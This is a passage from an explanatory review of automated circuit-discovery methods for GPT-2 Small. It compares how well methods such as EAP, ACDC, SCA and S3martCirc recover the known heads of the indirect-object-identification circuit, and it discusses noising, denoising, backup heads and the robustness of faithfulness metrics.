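| CD-T | 0 of 15 | 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 25 |

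Random choice would find only one or two of these heads, so the three EAP methods' selections clearly reflect something about the task. IBCircuit's five heads are also more than random choice would usually find, but ACDC's two are no better than chance.

CD-T found none of the 15 known heads, as random choice does in 20% of tries. It filled 12 of its 15 slots with MLPs, which left three for heads, and three heads drawn at random from the 144 would miss all the known ones 72% of the time. The result therefore shows that CD-T ranked MLPs highly, but is weak evidence of how well it ranks heads. The EAP methods each gave one slot to the first MLP and the other 14 to heads. EAP and EAP-IG each found nine known heads, and EAP-GP found ten.

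The gap between EAP-GP and the other two is one head, and Seth and colleagues ran each method with one random seed. The test therefore gives no good reason to prefer EAP-GP, which took about twice as long as EAP. The larger gaps between the EAP methods, IBCircuit and ACDC are less likely to come from the seed, but they could come from the software, because all six methods ran in CircuitKIT's own implementations rather than their inventors' released code. Seth and colleagues present the test as a check on their library and say it is not meant to rank methods in general.

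### Misses that may not be misses

The test counted heads on the full IOI list as wrong choices if they were not among the 15 in the answer key. Seth and colleagues mark those 15 on a grid of the model but don't list their numbers or explain why they left out the others.

ACDC's 15 choices included all 12 heads in layer 10, six of which are on the full list of 26: 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.7 and 10.10. ACDC was credited in the test with only two known heads, so at least four of its supposed errors are heads that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the circuit. Against the full list, ACDC found at least six heads, compared with 2.5 for random choice. That result is still weak, because half the heads in layer 10 are on the list, and choosing the whole layer arbitrarily would also find six.

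The shorter key leaves a wide range of possible scores for the EAP methods. EAP-IG returned 14 heads, nine of which were in the key. Its recall against all 26 known heads is therefore between 9/26 (0.35) and 14/26 (0.54), depending on how many of the other five are on the full list.

### Faithfulness of a larger circuit

The patching faithfulness score replaces activations outside the circuit with those from the corrupted prompt, while the ablation faithfulness score sets the outputs of everything outside the circuit to zero. The choice matters a lot for EAP-GP, whose circuit scored a perfect 1.00 with patching and 0.22 with ablation.

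Both scores probably describe the larger circuit of about 109 nodes, not the 15 components used to measure recall. Seth and colleagues don't state the circuit's size for this test, but in their demonstration of EAP-IG on the same model and task, a circuit of 46 nodes scored 0.97 with patching and 0.33 with ablation. The scores in the table are higher, at 1.00 and 0.70, which suggests a circuit with more than 46 nodes, although other settings may have differed too.

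A circuit of 109 nodes must contain at least 97 heads, because the model has only 12 MLPs. The circuit behind CD-T's perfect ablation score could therefore include many of the known heads missing from CD-T's top 15. High faithfulness is also less impressive at this size, because EAP-IG's circuit kept only 2.1 times as much of the logit difference as a random circuit of the same size.

ACDC did badly on recall and on both faithfulness scores. Seth and colleagues believe the projection onto nodes was at fault. The nine correct heads from 2023 make this plausible, but Seth and colleagues didn't test it by scoring ACDC's circuit before that step.

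The measure may also have contributed. CircuitKIT uses the logit difference by default, and Conmy and colleagues had found that this worked less well than KL divergence for ACDC on IOI. The stopping rule seems to differ too. As Seth and colleagues describe it, their version removes an edge if the measure stays close to the full model's value, whereas the original compares the measure after each removal with its value just before.

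### A sweep over every budget

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues avoided two of these problems when they tested SCA, their paraphrase-based method. They ranked only heads and checked the ranking against the full list of 26 known heads.

The two methods that filled all ten slots with known heads were SCA and EAP-IG. SCA's perfect score was slightly lucky. In a separate experiment with three random seeds, it averaged 9.3 heads out of ten. The same experiment shows what happened at larger budgets:

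| *K* | Known heads found by SCA, average | Recall | Precision | Known heads found by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.3 | 0.36 | 0.93 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 13.0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 3.6 |
| 26 | 16.0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 4.7 |
| 30 | 16.3 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 5.4 |
| 50 | 17.7 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 9.0 |

SCA found most of its known heads early. After the first 26 slots, 118 heads remained, including ten known ones. The next 24 slots added fewer than two known heads on average, while choosing at random from the remaining heads would have added two. SCA's ranking therefore didn't help find the other ten known heads within a budget of 50.

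The EAP methods did better over the whole ranking. Their average precision was between 0.86 and 0.89, compared with 0.69 for SCA in the main test and 0.66 over three seeds. Most of the difference came from the induction and duplicate-token heads, which SCA ranked lower.

SCA ranked the three name movers, the heads closest to the output, higher than EAP-IG did. Their average rank was 6.3 with EAP-IG and 2.3 with SCA, so SCA must have ranked them first, second and fourth. The averages for the four S-inhibition heads were closer, at 5.8 for SCA and 6.8 for EAP-IG. An experimenter testing only the top four heads would find all three name movers with SCA but at most two with EAP-IG, because three heads in the top four can't have an average rank of 6.3.

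These large differences in agreement with the manual list had little effect on a behavioural test. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues replaced the outputs of each method's top heads with corrupted ones, adding heads in ranked order, and measured how quickly the model lost the behaviour. On IOI, the model lost it at about the same rate with SCA's ranking as with those of the EAP methods.

SCA also recovered known heads in a comparison of 12 tasks, which had no fixed budget. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues looked for components that mattered for IOI but not for the other tasks. Of the seven heads they found, six are on the list (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.2) and one is not (8.3). Seven random heads would include 1.3 known ones on average. They found few heads partly because their search excluded any head that IOI shares with the other tasks.

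### Heads and single neurons in one ranking

Zheng and colleagues tested S3martCirc with a far larger pool of candidates, because they included 36,864 single MLP neurons. The budgets ranged from 50 to 200 nodes. Before counting known heads, they removed any selected node that had no connection to the input or output through other selected nodes. A method could therefore select a known head and not have it counted.

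S3martCirc recovered about as much of the IOI circuit as activation patching did, and more than the other methods. Attribution patching and its integrated-gradients version found substantially fewer known heads. IBCircuit and a version of Edge Pruning that masks nodes recovered especially few, even with 200 slots. S3martCirc also learns a mask, so the weak results of IBCircuit and Edge Pruning don't rule out mask learning in general.

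A random choice of 200 nodes from this pool would find only 0.14 known heads on average, but a method could beat this baseline just by preferring heads to neurons. Such a preference would be natural, because patching a whole head usually changes more of the model than patching one neuron. Fifty heads chosen at random would include 35% of the known ones on average, and 100 would include 69%. With a budget of 150 nodes, a method could recover the whole list by returning every head in the model. Even the smallest budget has room for all 26 known heads, although Zheng and colleagues write that perfect recovery is out of reach because there are so many nodes.

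A separate experiment measured how much accuracy fell when the selected nodes were removed from the model. S3martCirc's IOI circuits averaged 76 nodes, and removing them cut accuracy by 96%. Activation patching gave circuits of 39 nodes, and removing them cut accuracy by 71%, with a standard deviation of 26 points over three runs. Removing S3martCirc's circuits reduced accuracy more, but they had nearly twice as many nodes. Removing the circuits from the integrated-gradients method cut accuracy by only 0.2%, and removing those from Edge Pruning had no effect. IBCircuit produced no connected circuit in GPT-2 Small.

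On the acronym task, S3martCirc found four of the eight known heads: 1.0, 8.11, 10.10 and 11.4. It missed 2.2, 4.11, 5.8 and 9.9, all of which are also in the IOI circuit. Zheng and colleagues don't give this count for the other methods, so we can't tell whether S3martCirc recovers acronym heads better than they do. Removing its acronym circuits still cut accuracy by 97.5%, so a method can evidently disrupt a behaviour almost completely while finding only half of the known heads, especially if its circuit contains dozens of other nodes.

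### Why the rankings differ

Only the EAP family of methods appears in all three recent tests, and the versions differ between tests. The table shows how each method did where the researchers reported a comparable result.

| Method | Seth and colleagues, 15 slots | Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 10 slots | Zheng and colleagues, 50 to 200 slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | not tested | not tested | among the best |
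| EAP-IG or its node version | 9 of 15 | 10 of 10 | well below activation patching |
| IBCircuit | 5 of 15 | not tested | poor |
| ACDC | 2 of 15 | not tested | not tested |
| SCA | not tested | 10 of 10 | not tested |
| S3martCirc | not tested | not tested | among the best |

EAP-IG's scores of 9 out of 15 and 10 out of 10 may not conflict. The two studies used lists of 15 and 26 known heads, and the smaller budget tested only the top of the ranking, where mistakes are rarest. The same ranking could produce both scores if some of the heads that Seth and colleagues counted as wrong are on the longer list.

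EAP-IG's poor result in the third test is harder to explain this way. The most likely cause is the pool of single neurons. Attribution patching approximates the effect of attention heads better than that of some MLPs, and small errors matter more with so many candidates. If a method inflated the scores of just 0.5% of the neurons, they could fill 184 of 200 slots. Activation patching measures each effect directly, so it wouldn't have this problem. The removal test fits this explanation, because deleting nodes that include several name movers and S-inhibition heads should have reduced accuracy by more than 0.2%. Ranking the heads separately would have shown whether the neurons were responsible, but Zheng and colleagues didn't do this.

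The pool could also explain some of IBCircuit's decline, as IBCircuit had to learn 156 mask values in CircuitKIT but about 37,000 in the S3martCirc test. The rule that discards unconnected nodes made the task even harder, because IBCircuit could get credit for a head only if it also selected a path through that head. CD-T's zero in the CircuitKIT test also depends on the pool, since CD-T found three of the four S-inhibition heads when Hsu and colleagues ranked only heads.

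The prompts also differed. Zheng and colleagues filled a single sentence template with different names, places and objects, while Zhang, Zhao and colleagues gave SCA 100 examples with five paraphrases each, so the wording varied much more. The corrupted prompts strongly affected the results in 2023, so differences like these could change which heads a method finds even if the pool, key and budget were the same.

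New methods may also have had an advantage because their inventors could tune them to recover the known heads. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues chose five paraphrases partly because that number recovered the most known heads at *K* = 26. The effect was small. SCA found 16 heads with five paraphrases and between 15 and 15.7 with other numbers.

The effect may have been larger for S3martCirc. Zheng and colleagues varied how many steps of role assignment follow each step of circuit discovery, and the share of known heads recovered kept rising as they added steps. Going from two steps to six also raised the drop in accuracy from 71% to about 96%, which matches their main results, so those probably used the better setting. They also varied how the loss weighted matching the full model's output against giving the right answer. A weight of 0.75 on matching the output worked best for both accuracy and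 recovery, and performance fell sharply when they removed the right-answer term. A fair comparison would tune every method on one behaviour and count known heads on another.

Neither Seth and colleagues nor Zhang, Zhao and colleagues included results for activation patching itself, though it takes little compute for the heads of GPT-2 Small. This is the most useful missing result. Without it, their tests can't show whether EAP missed a head because its estimates were wrong or because the head would score low even with exact estimates.

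## Which known heads are missed, and why?

On the IOI task, methods are most likely to miss early heads whose output matters only because later heads use it, and late heads whose removal other heads compensate for. Some misses come from errors in gradient estimates. Many others would remain even if researchers measured every effect exactly, because a head's score depends on the choice of prompts and on what the rest of the model is doing.

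### The corrupted prompt and interactions between heads

Experimenters usually read a patching score as the contribution of one head. But the residual stream carries everything else around that head to later layers, where the two combine in non-linear ways. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, separate the head's own effect from this interaction. Let *Y*(*x*) be the logit difference on the clean prompt *x*, and *Y*(*x′*) the logit difference on the corrupted prompt *x′*. Let *Y*(*x*, *h*(*x′*)) be the logit difference when the model runs on *x* but head *h* outputs what it would output on *x′*. Then

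$$\text{NIE} = Y(x) - Y(x, h(x')), \qquad \text{PIE} = Y(x', h(x)) - Y(x')$$

NIE, the natural indirect effect, is the noising score, and PIE, the pure indirect effect, is the denoising score. The interaction is the difference between them:

$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE}$$

A positive interaction means the head matters more when the rest of the model has clean input, and a negative one means it matters less.

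*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest cases in a toy model. Two heads each output 1, or 0 when ablated, and a function turns their sum *s* into the model's output. An OR gate, 1 − max(0, 1 − *s*), outputs 1 if either head is active, and an AND gate, max(0, *s* − 1), outputs 1 only if both are. An "adder" outputs *s* itself. The table shows the scores for one head. In the adder case, the other head outputs 1.5 instead of 1.

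| Gate | Output with both heads | Other head only | This head only | Neither | Noising score | Denoising score | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adder | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As in Heimersheim and Nanda's example, noising misses the OR heads and denoising misses the AND heads.

The early heads of the IOI circuit behave much like the AND gate. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues scored all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 prompt pairs, using three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt. Noising ranked the nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads between 2nd and 26th, so a budget of 26 heads would include them all. Denoising ranked them between 19th and 139th, with only 5.5 in the top 26. Restoring an induction head's output in the corrupted run brings back the signal that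 "John" is a repeat, but that prompt contains neither "John" nor "Mary", so the name movers cannot use the signal.

The size of the interaction depends on how different the two prompts are. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues show that

$$\text{INT} = \delta_h^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_{\text{rest}}$$

where δ<sub>*h*</sub> is the change in the head's output between the prompts, δ<sub>rest</sub> is the change in everything that goes around the head, and *H̄* is the average curvature of the computation downstream. Similar prompts make both changes small, so noising and denoising nearly agree. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.919, where 1 means the same order. With three unrelated names it was 0.509.

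The swap is not a better test despite the closer agreement, because noising with swapped names leaves all four induction heads outside the top 26, including 5.5, which ranks second when the names are unrelated. This is probably because a name still repeats after the swap, so much of what these heads contribute is the same in both prompts. With those four heads missed, recall at a budget of 26 can be at most 22/26, or 0.85, even with exact measurements.

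The choice between noising and denoising also matters more in larger models. With unrelated names, the rank correlation on IOI fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium, and on Greater-Than it fell to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

### Heads that other heads can replace

Attribution patching does no better than noising on the OR gate, because it measures the slope with both heads on, where the gate's output is flat. When Chen and colleagues ran existing methods on the toy model, EAP found neither head, and ACDC and Edge Pruning each kept one, as expected from the earlier two-head example.

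They then looked for the same patterns in GPT-2 Small on IOI by running each method once with noising and once with denoising. They labelled an edge OR if only denoising selected it, AND if only noising did, and adder if both did. Ablation supported the labels. In an OR gate with two edges, the effect on the output, measured by KL divergence, was 0.28 with both edges, 0.27 with either one alone and 0 with neither. In an AND gate, removing one edge cut the effect from 0.50 to 0.04 or less. The OR gates almost always joined edges from heads with the same function, as one would expect of backup heads.

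Chen and colleagues recommend combining the two directions, which at most doubles the computation. For EAP, they add the clean-prompt and corrupted-prompt estimates. Removing the combined circuits from the model did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone, so the combined circuits had missed less. But Chen and colleagues did not count known heads, and a fixed budget may reduce the benefit. In the toy model, adding the exact noising and denoising scores gives each OR or AND head a score of 1, while the adder heads get 2 and 3. Heads with independent effects would therefore still fill the first slots.

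Compensation can hide a main head as well as a backup. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that head 9.9, a name mover, had the largest denoising score of any head, 2.575. The interaction was −2.281, which left a noising score of 0.294. That score ranked 12th, so a noising method that selects ten heads would miss it. The four backups that most resemble name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising.

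Not all of the compensation comes from backups. The joint effect of corrupting two sets of heads, *A* and *B*, is

$$\text{NIE}(A \cup B) = \text{NIE}(A) + \text{NIE}(B) + \text{xINT}(A, B)$$

where xINT, the cross-interaction, is the amount by which either set's effect changes once the other set is corrupted. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, has a noising score of −1.25 in the intact model and +0.27 after the name movers are gone. The cross-interaction is therefore 1.52. By the same formula, the name movers' joint effect would be 1.52 larger if 10.7 were already corrupted. Normally, 10.7 stops working against the answer when the name movers fail, and this makes their failure look less serious.

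In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compare this with a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it first. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so her throw seems to make no difference. Her throw does make a difference if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

To apply the same idea to heads, the experimenter corrupts one set and pins some later heads to their original outputs so that they cannot compensate. Without pinning, the backups had a larger effect than the name movers, at 0.74 against 0.14. Pinning reversed the order, with the name movers at 1.16 and the backups at 0.60. Six of the eight backups are in layers 10 and 11, so they can compensate when name mover 9.6 or 9.9 is corrupted.

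Pinning helps reveal the main heads, but finding a dormant backup requires switching the main heads off. The backups also differ in how much they depend on the name movers. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 have almost the same effect whether or not the name movers work, but head 10.2's noising score rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers fail. Its denoising score in the intact model is only 0.12, so combining noising with denoising would not make it stand out.

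*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that some backups are impossible to find from the intact model. If a backup is completely dormant, its activation, gradient and ablation effect there can all match those of an irrelevant head. The paper's method, CoAx, instead scores a head *u* by how much its effect grows after removing a set *S* of main heads:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ present})$$

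Here 𝓔 measures how much ablating *u* changes the logits, with more weight on tokens to which the model assigns higher probability. Subtracting the effect in the intact model keeps heads that were already important from outranking the backups.

The table shows how well each score separated the eight IOI backup heads from the other 133 candidates. AtP* is Kramár and colleagues' corrected form of attribution patching.

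| Score | Name movers during the test | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | present | 0.581 |
| Single-head ablation | present | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | present | 0.650 |
| AtP* | present | 0.665 |
| Gradient score | removed | 0.767 |
| CoAx | present, then removed | 0.941 |

The difference is larger at the top of the ranking, which is the part a head budget uses. Average precision was 0.557 for CoAx and 0.098 for AtP*. A random order would score about 0.09, so AtP* was hardly better than chance at putting backups first. As a control, the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, and the area under the curve for CoAx fell to 0.40. The backups evidently become active because the name movers are lost, not because of damage in general.

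CoAx works only if the experimenter already knows the main heads. JuntaLearner, proposed by Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, doesn't require this. It gives every head a trainable score and uses the scores to draw random sets of heads. It patches each set as a group, then raises the scores of heads in sets with large effects. A set can include both a main head and its backup, which exposes their joint effect. The sets shrink during training, from 20 heads to one in GPT-2 Small, to separate the important heads from those that happened to be drawn with them. JuntaLearner produces a ranking of all heads, so it suits a fixed budget.

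There is still little evidence that this finds more of the right heads. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues measured how much of the behaviour disappears when they patch a circuit, giving extra weight to small circuits. Across 15 combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner averaged 0.65 with one setting per model, compared with 0.64 for patching heads one at a time and 0.56 for EAP. On GPT-2 Small, the three methods differed by only a few hundredths on nearly every measure. Pinning all eligible witnesses worsened the scores in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B, even though it had put the IOI name movers above their backups. The researchers did not report how many of the 26 known heads JuntaLearner recovers.

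### Errors in the linear estimate

Gradient methods can miss a head that exact patching would find. *When Attribution Patching Lies* gives an example from the IOI circuit. Head 4.11 had the seventh-largest effect under activation patching, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. With 20 slots, attribution patching found all of the 20 heads with the largest true effects except 4.11. The paper calls 4.11 a duplicate-token head, but Wang and colleagues list it as a previous-token head.

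The proposed correction adds the next term of the Taylor series to the estimate:

$$\hat{\Delta}_2 = \delta^\top \nabla f + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\, \delta$$

Here δ is the change in the head's output and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. Calculating all of *H* would take a lot of compute, but the formula needs only the product *H*δ. A second backward pass gives this product by differentiating the number δ<sup>⊤</sup>∇*f*.

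A single correction isn't enough if the patch moves the head far along a curve. In the earlier example of a saturated name mover, it raises the estimate from 0.12 to only 0.83, when the true value is 3.98. The paper therefore also divides the patch into several steps and corrects each one separately. With five steps, the estimate becomes 3.96. The same problem occurs in a real model, Pythia-410M. On IOI, a single correction raised the average error on the five most important components from 22% to 47%, while five steps lowered it to 18%.

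To decide which heads need correcting, the paper compares the size of the added term with that of the original estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\delta^\top \nabla f|}$$

A value near 1 means the correction is about as large as the estimate. Head 4.11 had a value of 1.32, well above the suggested warning level of 0.3. The correction moved 4.11 up to 12th, and all 20 heads were then in the top 20. Correcting only flagged components achieved 97% of the full improvement on IOI with 28% of the compute.

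On Greater-Than, the five-step version raised the overlap between the estimated and true top five heads from 70.1% to 83.2%, or from about 3.5 to 4.2 heads on average. The true ranking again comes from activation patching, not from the manual list. Even a perfect estimate would miss every head that activation patching misses, so this correction can't recover a dormant backup head.

Using more prompts won't necessarily fix these errors either. According to *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), each component's error tends to be similar across prompts of the same task, so averaging won't remove it. But this consistency also makes the errors easier to correct. A few components account for most of the total error, so the paper proposes patching those exactly and using the results to learn a correction for the rest. For each component *i*, the final estimate is

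$$\hat{\Delta}_i = \begin{cases} \Delta_i & \text{if measured exactly} \\ g_i + c_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where Δ<sub>*i*</sub> is the exact effect, *g*<sub>*i*</sub> the attribution estimate and *c*<sub>*i*</sub> the learned correction.

### Effects that cancel

A ranking by signed score puts the negative name movers near the bottom, but the sign of a head's effect can change. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that corrupting S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm done by both negative name movers. Backup head 11.2 scores −0.36 in the intact model and +0.24 once the name movers are removed. If a method removes heads one after another, the same head can therefore score as harmful or helpful depending on which heads the method has already removed.

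The 118 heads outside the IOI circuit show the same reversal as a group. Corrupting them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already corrupted. Corrupting all 144 heads therefore lowers the logit difference by less than corrupting only the 26 in the circuit (3.68 against 4.75).

Ranking heads by absolute value keeps the negative heads but may select a group that supports the behaviour less well. In the test by Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, patching the top heads from a signed ranking removed more of the behaviour than patching the top heads from an absolute ranking. With exact patching, the average scores were 0.64 for the signed ranking and 0.56 for the absolute one. With EAP, they were 0.56 and 0.39. An absolute ranking includes heads that work against the right answer, and corrupting those heads restores some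 of the behaviour.

A head's effects at different tokens can also cancel. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 1.0 at the second "John" and lowers it by 0.9 at "to". Adding the effects gives 0.1, so the head ranks below one that contributes 0.2 at a single token. Adding absolute values gives 1.9 and avoids the cancellation, but favours heads with small effects everywhere. A head that contributes 0.1 at each of the 14 tokens in the example sentence scores 1.4 and outranks a head that contributes 1.0 at only one token.

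*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* measured both problems for EAP on IOI in GPT-2 Small. To test for cancellation, the researchers ranked the edges by the sum of their absolute scores over positions, then by the absolute value of their summed signed scores. The top 1% of edges in the two rankings differed by 17.1%, or about 56 of 325 edges. Using different samples of prompts changed only 3.9%, so chance explains little of the difference. The test for the second problem compared the absolute sum with the largest score at any one position and gave a similar result, 17.5% against 3.6% across prompt samples.

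Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each edge separately at every position. It also scores the connections that attention makes between positions, which ordinary EAP doesn't treat as edges. For a head that receives information at position *t*, PEAP replaces the query at *t*, or the key or value at one earlier position, with its corrupted version. It then recomputes the head's output exactly and uses the gradient only for the remaining layers:

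$$\hat{s} = (z_t - z^*_t)^\top \nabla_{z_t} f$$

where *z*<sub>*t*</sub> is the head's original output at *t* and *z*\*<sub>*t*</sub> is the recomputed one.

Separate positions are harder to average when prompts have different lengths. The researchers solved this with a schema, which divides every prompt into the same sequence of labelled parts. For example, "War" and "Black Plague" can both be labelled as the subject, although one is longer. Circuits based on schemas that a language model wrote and applied were about as faithful as those based on human schemas.

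On both IOI and Greater-Than, PEAP reached high faithfulness with much smaller circuits than EAP did. The comparison did not include a count of known heads, so it doesn't show how many heads position-blind methods miss because of cancellation. A head needs only one high-scoring edge to enter a circuit, so a method can lose some of a head's edges to cancellation and still find the head.

### Which causes hide which heads

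A single ranking is unlikely to put all 26 IOI heads at the top, because a test that ranks one class highly can miss another. The table lists the main reasons each class is missed. Two of them, prompt pairs that differ only at a late word and RelP's fixed attention weights, come from the earlier account of patching methods.

| Class | What can hide the heads | What can bring them out |
|---|---|---|
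| Previous-token | prompts that differ only at the subject's second mention; denoising with unrelated names; the linear estimate (4.11) | noising with unrelated names |
| Duplicate-token | denoising with unrelated names | noising with unrelated names |
| Induction | swapped names; denoising with unrelated names | noising with unrelated names |
| S-inhibition | denoising with unrelated names; fixed attention weights | noising with unrelated names |
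| Name mover | compensation by later heads | denoising; pinning later heads |
| Negative name mover | ranking by signed score | ranking by absolute value |
| Backup name mover | noising, for those that resemble name movers; dormancy, for others such as 10.2 | denoising, for those that resemble name movers; removing the name movers first, for the others |

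## Does a missed head mean that the method is wrong?

A missed head doesn't prove that the method failed. Some of the misses described so far would remain even if researchers measured every effect exactly, and some heads on the IOI list barely passed the test for inclusion. A miss has four possible explanations, and different evidence would support each.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
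|---|---|
| The method failed | Exact patching, with the same prompts and measure, gives the head a large effect, but the method ranks it low |
| The list is wrong or incomplete | Removing the listed head does nothing, even after related heads are gone, or adding unlisted heads makes the circuit behave more like the model |
| The model has several sufficient circuits | Circuits with different heads each reproduce the behaviour, and the intact model uses all of them |
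| The method and the list answer different questions | The miss disappears when the method uses the same prompts, ablation and measure as the list |

When attribution patching missed head 4.11, the method was at fault, because exact patching ranked the head seventh. A missed backup head is harder to classify. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a toy model whose task has two parts. Node A does one part, and either B1 or B2 can do the other, but B1 normally keeps B2 inactive. A circuit of A and B1 performs as well as the full model, so it is perfectly faithful, yet it omits B2.

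The completeness test shows that the circuit lacks B2. Removing B1 cuts the circuit's score from 1 to 0.5, while the full model still scores 1 because B2 takes over. Niels and Iván think one can argue for or against requiring a circuit to include backup heads. If the list is meant to show only the heads the model normally uses, leaving out B2 isn't a mistake.

### High overlap, low faithfulness

In 2023, researchers judged automated methods largely by their overlap with manual circuits. Hanna and colleagues challenged this in 2024. They found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the manual IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%, meaning that it did no better than the full model does on corrupted prompts. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%.

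The IOI result doesn't show that EAP chose the wrong heads. The manual list contains no MLPs, and a count of nodes doesn't measure whether the circuit includes the edges between them. In the faithfulness test, every missing edge carries a corrupted signal, so a circuit can have nearly all the right heads and still fail because too many of the edges connecting them are missing.

Overlap also treats all components as equally important. On subject–verb agreement, at about 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped more with the activation patching circuit than EAP-IG's did. But EAP's circuit was much less faithful, probably because it lacked the edge from the embedding to the first MLP. Hanna and colleagues suggest weighting each edge by its importance, which would require researchers to publish edge scores with their circuits.

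They also compared circuits across nine tasks. For each task they took the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness, measured its overlap with every other circuit, and ran it on the other tasks. Overlap and faithfulness were closely related overall, with a correlation of 0.86 for nodes. But circuits that share almost nothing will usually fail on each other's tasks, and nearly identical ones will usually succeed. Moderate overlap was a poor guide:

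| Pair of tasks | Jaccard overlap of nodes | Faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") and naming a capital's country | 0.58 | 0.61 for the category circuit, 0.2 for the country circuit |
| Greater-Than with prices and with a list of years | 0.64 | high in both directions |

Jaccard overlap is the same in both directions, but faithfulness may not be. The category circuit was much larger than the others, which probably helped it perform other tasks. Hanna and colleagues also tried recall because it depends on direction. Recall reflected the category circuit's broad coverage, but overestimated the similarity of other pairs, such as Greater-Than and the category task.

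Hanna and colleagues still thought measuring overlap could be useful. A faithful circuit can lack components, including ones that work against the right answer, and comparing it with a complete reference circuit would show what is missing. But they doubted that manually identified circuits were reliable enough to serve as that reference.

### Faithfulness depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) criticized faithfulness metrics in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They reviewed seven circuit studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. They then retested the manual IOI circuit, which had originally scored 87%, changing one detail at a time.

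| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of heads | much higher, with a median well over 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
| Insert outputs from single three-name prompts instead of averages | lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | higher |
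| Use prompts in which the repeated name comes first | higher than when it comes second |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average the percentages | much higher |

A score over 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. Miller and colleagues found this worrying because the edge test at specific positions best matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. Scores also varied between prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points and a few outliers reaching tens of thousands of percent.

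*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) gives a less alarming explanation for the outliers. With *C*<sub>*n*</sub> as the circuit's score on prompt *n* and *M*<sub>*n*</sub> as the model's, the two ways to average over *N* prompts are

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \frac{C_n}{M_n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sum_n C_n}{\sum_n M_n}$$

Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.00 and 0.02, and the circuit's are 3.60 and 0.50. The circuit recovers 90% of the model's difference on the first prompt and 2,500% on the second, an average of 1,295%. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 4.10/4.02, or 102%. The paper argues that extreme values on prompts like the second come from dividing by a small number and don't indicate a major defect in the circuit. It argues for using the ratio of totals, partly because discovery methods also add up their scores over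 prompts. Wang and colleagues calculated their 87% this way.

This weakens the evidence from outliers, but it doesn't explain the changes caused by different ablations or prove that the circuit matches the model on every prompt. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used KL divergence, which doesn't involve dividing by the model's logit difference. It still found ordinary prompts on which the IOI and docstring circuits behaved unlike the full model.

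Miller and colleagues also showed that a mismatch in ablation can produce false misses. They used two models built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a transformer's weights, so researchers know exactly how the model works. One program outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". In this model, the edge from the input to a second-layer head matters only because it carries each token's position, which is the same in every prompt. Replacing the edge's signal with the one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, but setting it to zero removes the position information.

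Conmy and colleagues had included this edge in their answer key because the model needs it under zero ablation. But the three methods they tested, ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP, all ablated with signals from other prompts, and the model does not need the edge under that kind of ablation. Miller and colleagues changed the key to match the methods' ablation and adapted the two node-based methods to score edges. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly.

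The same issue affects IOI. Zero ablation also removes the signal that a name should come next, while replacing a head's output with its average over three-name prompts preserves that signal. The results of a method that uses zero ablation may therefore differ from the list of 26 heads for a valid reason.

### Circuits that don't make the model's mistakes

By 2026, researchers could compare the manual circuit with several automated ones under more than one ablation. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues also tested whether each circuit reproduces the model's wrong answers. GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. The agreement figures below come from the ablation that replaces outputs with averages.

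| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness (averages) | Faithfulness (three-name prompts) | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
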